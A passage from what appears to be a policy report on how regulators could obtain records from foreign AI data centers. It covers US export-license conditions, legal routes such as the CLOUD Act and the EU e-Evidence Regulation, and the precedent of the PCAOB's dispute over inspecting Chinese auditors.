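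The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to BIS. The procedures must prevent military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also list any intended remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security and verify that, unless BIS agrees, the recipient will not pass models trained on the chips to users not named in the application.

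BIS receives all this information before the chips leave the United States, when the buyer has the most reason to cooperate. The rule is weaker after export because it does not require the Chinese data center to log remote sessions, update the list of users or admit American inspectors, though BIS could add such conditions to an individual license. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate," but it cannot visit a site in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

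BIS appears to have underestimated the paperwork. It expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to check a large cloud company's remote users. The rule also refers to the usual five-year retention period for export records, and BIS estimated the burden of keeping them at less than a minute.

### Approved data centers

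Operators outside China can seek approval in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers join an existing program for trusted foreign buyers, so that approved facilities could receive chips more quickly. Applicants must certify that they will keep the required records and let US officials review their compliance on site. This is the closest existing arrangement to a license condition that works across a border.

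In January 2025 the Biden administration added security obligations for approved data centers as part of its AI Diffusion Rule (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The regulations, as displayed in August 2026 on the customs reference site CustomsMobile, required an approved operator to have a credible plan for meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a record of having met them. The operator and its parent and subsidiary companies also could not have ties to foreign military or intelligence users. The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so applicants would need to check which of these conditions still apply.

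An operator's promise to admit inspectors binds only the operator. If its own government forbids the visit, the United States can withdraw the approval and stop further shipments, but it still can't see the records.

### Legal routes to a foreign file

| Route | What it can reach | When a licensing authority could use it |
|---|---|---|
| License condition | Whatever the operator agreed to provide | Routine checks, unless local law forbids them |
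| Host government's consent | Whatever the two governments agree on, including visits | Routine checks |
| Legal assistance treaty | Evidence for a particular criminal case | Serious cases that can wait |
| US CLOUD Act | Customer data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls | Investigations with a warrant, court order or subpoena |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Customer data from providers that serve people in the EU | Criminal cases |

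Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one government asks another to collect evidence under the second country's law. This respects that country's courts but is slow. A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. By then, an operator that kept detailed telemetry for 90 days would have deleted it, unless the request had first led to a preservation order.

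Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The act requires providers of communications or remote computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control," wherever they store it. A company that rents accelerators to the public probably counts as a provider, because the law defines remote computing to include processing as well as storage. The act does not give investigators new grounds for demanding data, and it does not help them get data from a foreign operator with no ties to the United States. U.S. agreements with Britain and Australia let investigators on each side send orders in serious criminal cases directly to the other side's providers.

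A lab that only trains its own models is not a provider, because it has no customers. But American courts have long applied a similar test of control to ordinary business records. In 1984 a federal appeals court upheld fines of about $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had a branch in Miami, for its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches. The bank had cited local secrecy law. An American subpoena could likewise reach a foreign data center's chip inventory if the company that controlled it did business in the United States.

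The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can request subscriber details for any crime, but can generally demand traffic data or content only for offenses with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30 days. An inspector could not use the regulation just to compare a chip register with the machines in the hall.

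Other laws restrict disclosure to foreign authorities. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business license. Under the EU's data protection law, a foreign order alone does not usually justify transferring personal data unless an international agreement supports it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the content of communications directly to foreign governments, but U.S. agreements with Britain and Australia lift that restriction for qualifying orders.

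An operator subject to conflicting disclosure laws in two countries can be penalized in one for handing over a file and in the other for withholding it. Raising the fine for withholding doesn't help if the country that forbids disclosure can close the business.

### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

American regulators spent more than a decade trying to read auditors' records in China. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. Inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record the evidence behind its opinion on a company's accounts. Chinese firms such as Alibaba raised billions of dollars on American exchanges, but China would not let the board inspect their auditors, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

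The SEC first tried to pressure the auditors. In December 2012 it brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for refusing to produce papers for fraud investigations. The firms replied that Chinese law prohibited them from handing the papers over. A judge at the agency barred four of them for six months, but they appealed and settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, without serving the ban. The United States and China had agreed in 2013 on a procedure for sharing papers in individual investigations, but this did not lead to regular inspections.

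In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that its staff had invented about $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The law required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if China blocked inspections of the company's auditor for three years in a row. About 200 companies were at risk of a ban, and Congress was considering a bill to shorten the period to two years.

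China signed an agreement on August 26, 2022, 20 months after the act became law. It allowed the board to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete, unredacted papers, keep what it needed and question staff. Chinese officials said the papers would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, so inspectors may never have seen some of the most sensitive papers.

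More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in seven, where the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts were not necessarily false. The board chose the audits partly for their risk and often finds many problems on a first visit, so seven out of eight is not a fair estimate for all Chinese audits. In November 2023, the board announced fines of $7 million against PwC's firms in China and Hong Kong, whose staff had shared answers to training tests.

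Throughout the dispute, American rules required auditors to keep their papers for seven years. When inspections began in September 2022, the auditors could already have lawfully destroyed the papers for any audit they had finished before September 2015. A licensing law could prevent this by pausing the retention period whenever a foreign government blocks an inspection.

### Whether chip supply gives the same leverage

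The threat of delisting is the best explanation for China's change of position. Talks and fines had failed for years, and the agreement came after Congress set a deadline that the SEC had no discretion to waive. Other factors may have helped, such as China's weak economy in 2022 and the departure of the state-owned companies, but delisting threatened companies that China wanted to protect, and China could end the threat by giving access. The board reviews its access every year, so the threat could return if China stopped cooperating.

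Export controls have produced similar results on a smaller scale. China's Commerce Ministry has to arrange BIS's visits to buyers of American goods. In October 2022 BIS announced that a company would face tighter restrictions if its government blocked a visit for 60 days, and could lose access to most American technology after another 60. By December the ministry had allowed enough visits for BIS to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of buyers it could not verify. BIS moved nine Russian companies to a stricter list. The visits in China were much less intrusive than reading job records, and they resumed during a general improvement in relations, so they are only modest evidence that China would open its data centers.

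Chip supply is probably weaker leverage against China than a stock listing was, because a chip keeps working after delivery, while a company needs its listing every day. The United States can withhold only future shipments, and these matter less as China makes more of its own chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for their market. China can also retaliate. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released the remote-access rule.

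The United States has much more influence over countries that import nearly all their advanced chips, because it can restrict their supply. BIS has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia would therefore find it harder than China to refuse a request for records. The same pressure could also persuade a government to buy Chinese chips, which would not require it to accept American inspectors.

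Few other governments could copy this approach. Brazil, for example, can't withhold chips from an American operator, but it could refuse to license the operator's local data centers, or bar it from selling services to Brazilians, unless the operator provided records from its data centers abroad. The operator might agree if the Brazilian market was worth enough to it.

An authority can rely less on later cooperation if it collects key records before a dispute begins. It could require each licensed company to keep a current copy of its foreign chip register and job totals at its domestic office, and to send the latest root of each foreign site's log every day. If the host government later blocked access to the full records, the authority would still have the totals. If the government restored access three years later, inspectors could use the roots to check whether anyone had changed the files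 in the meantime. If the host country forbids even the domestic copy, the authority would know before approving the site or the chips that it could not rely on seeing the records.
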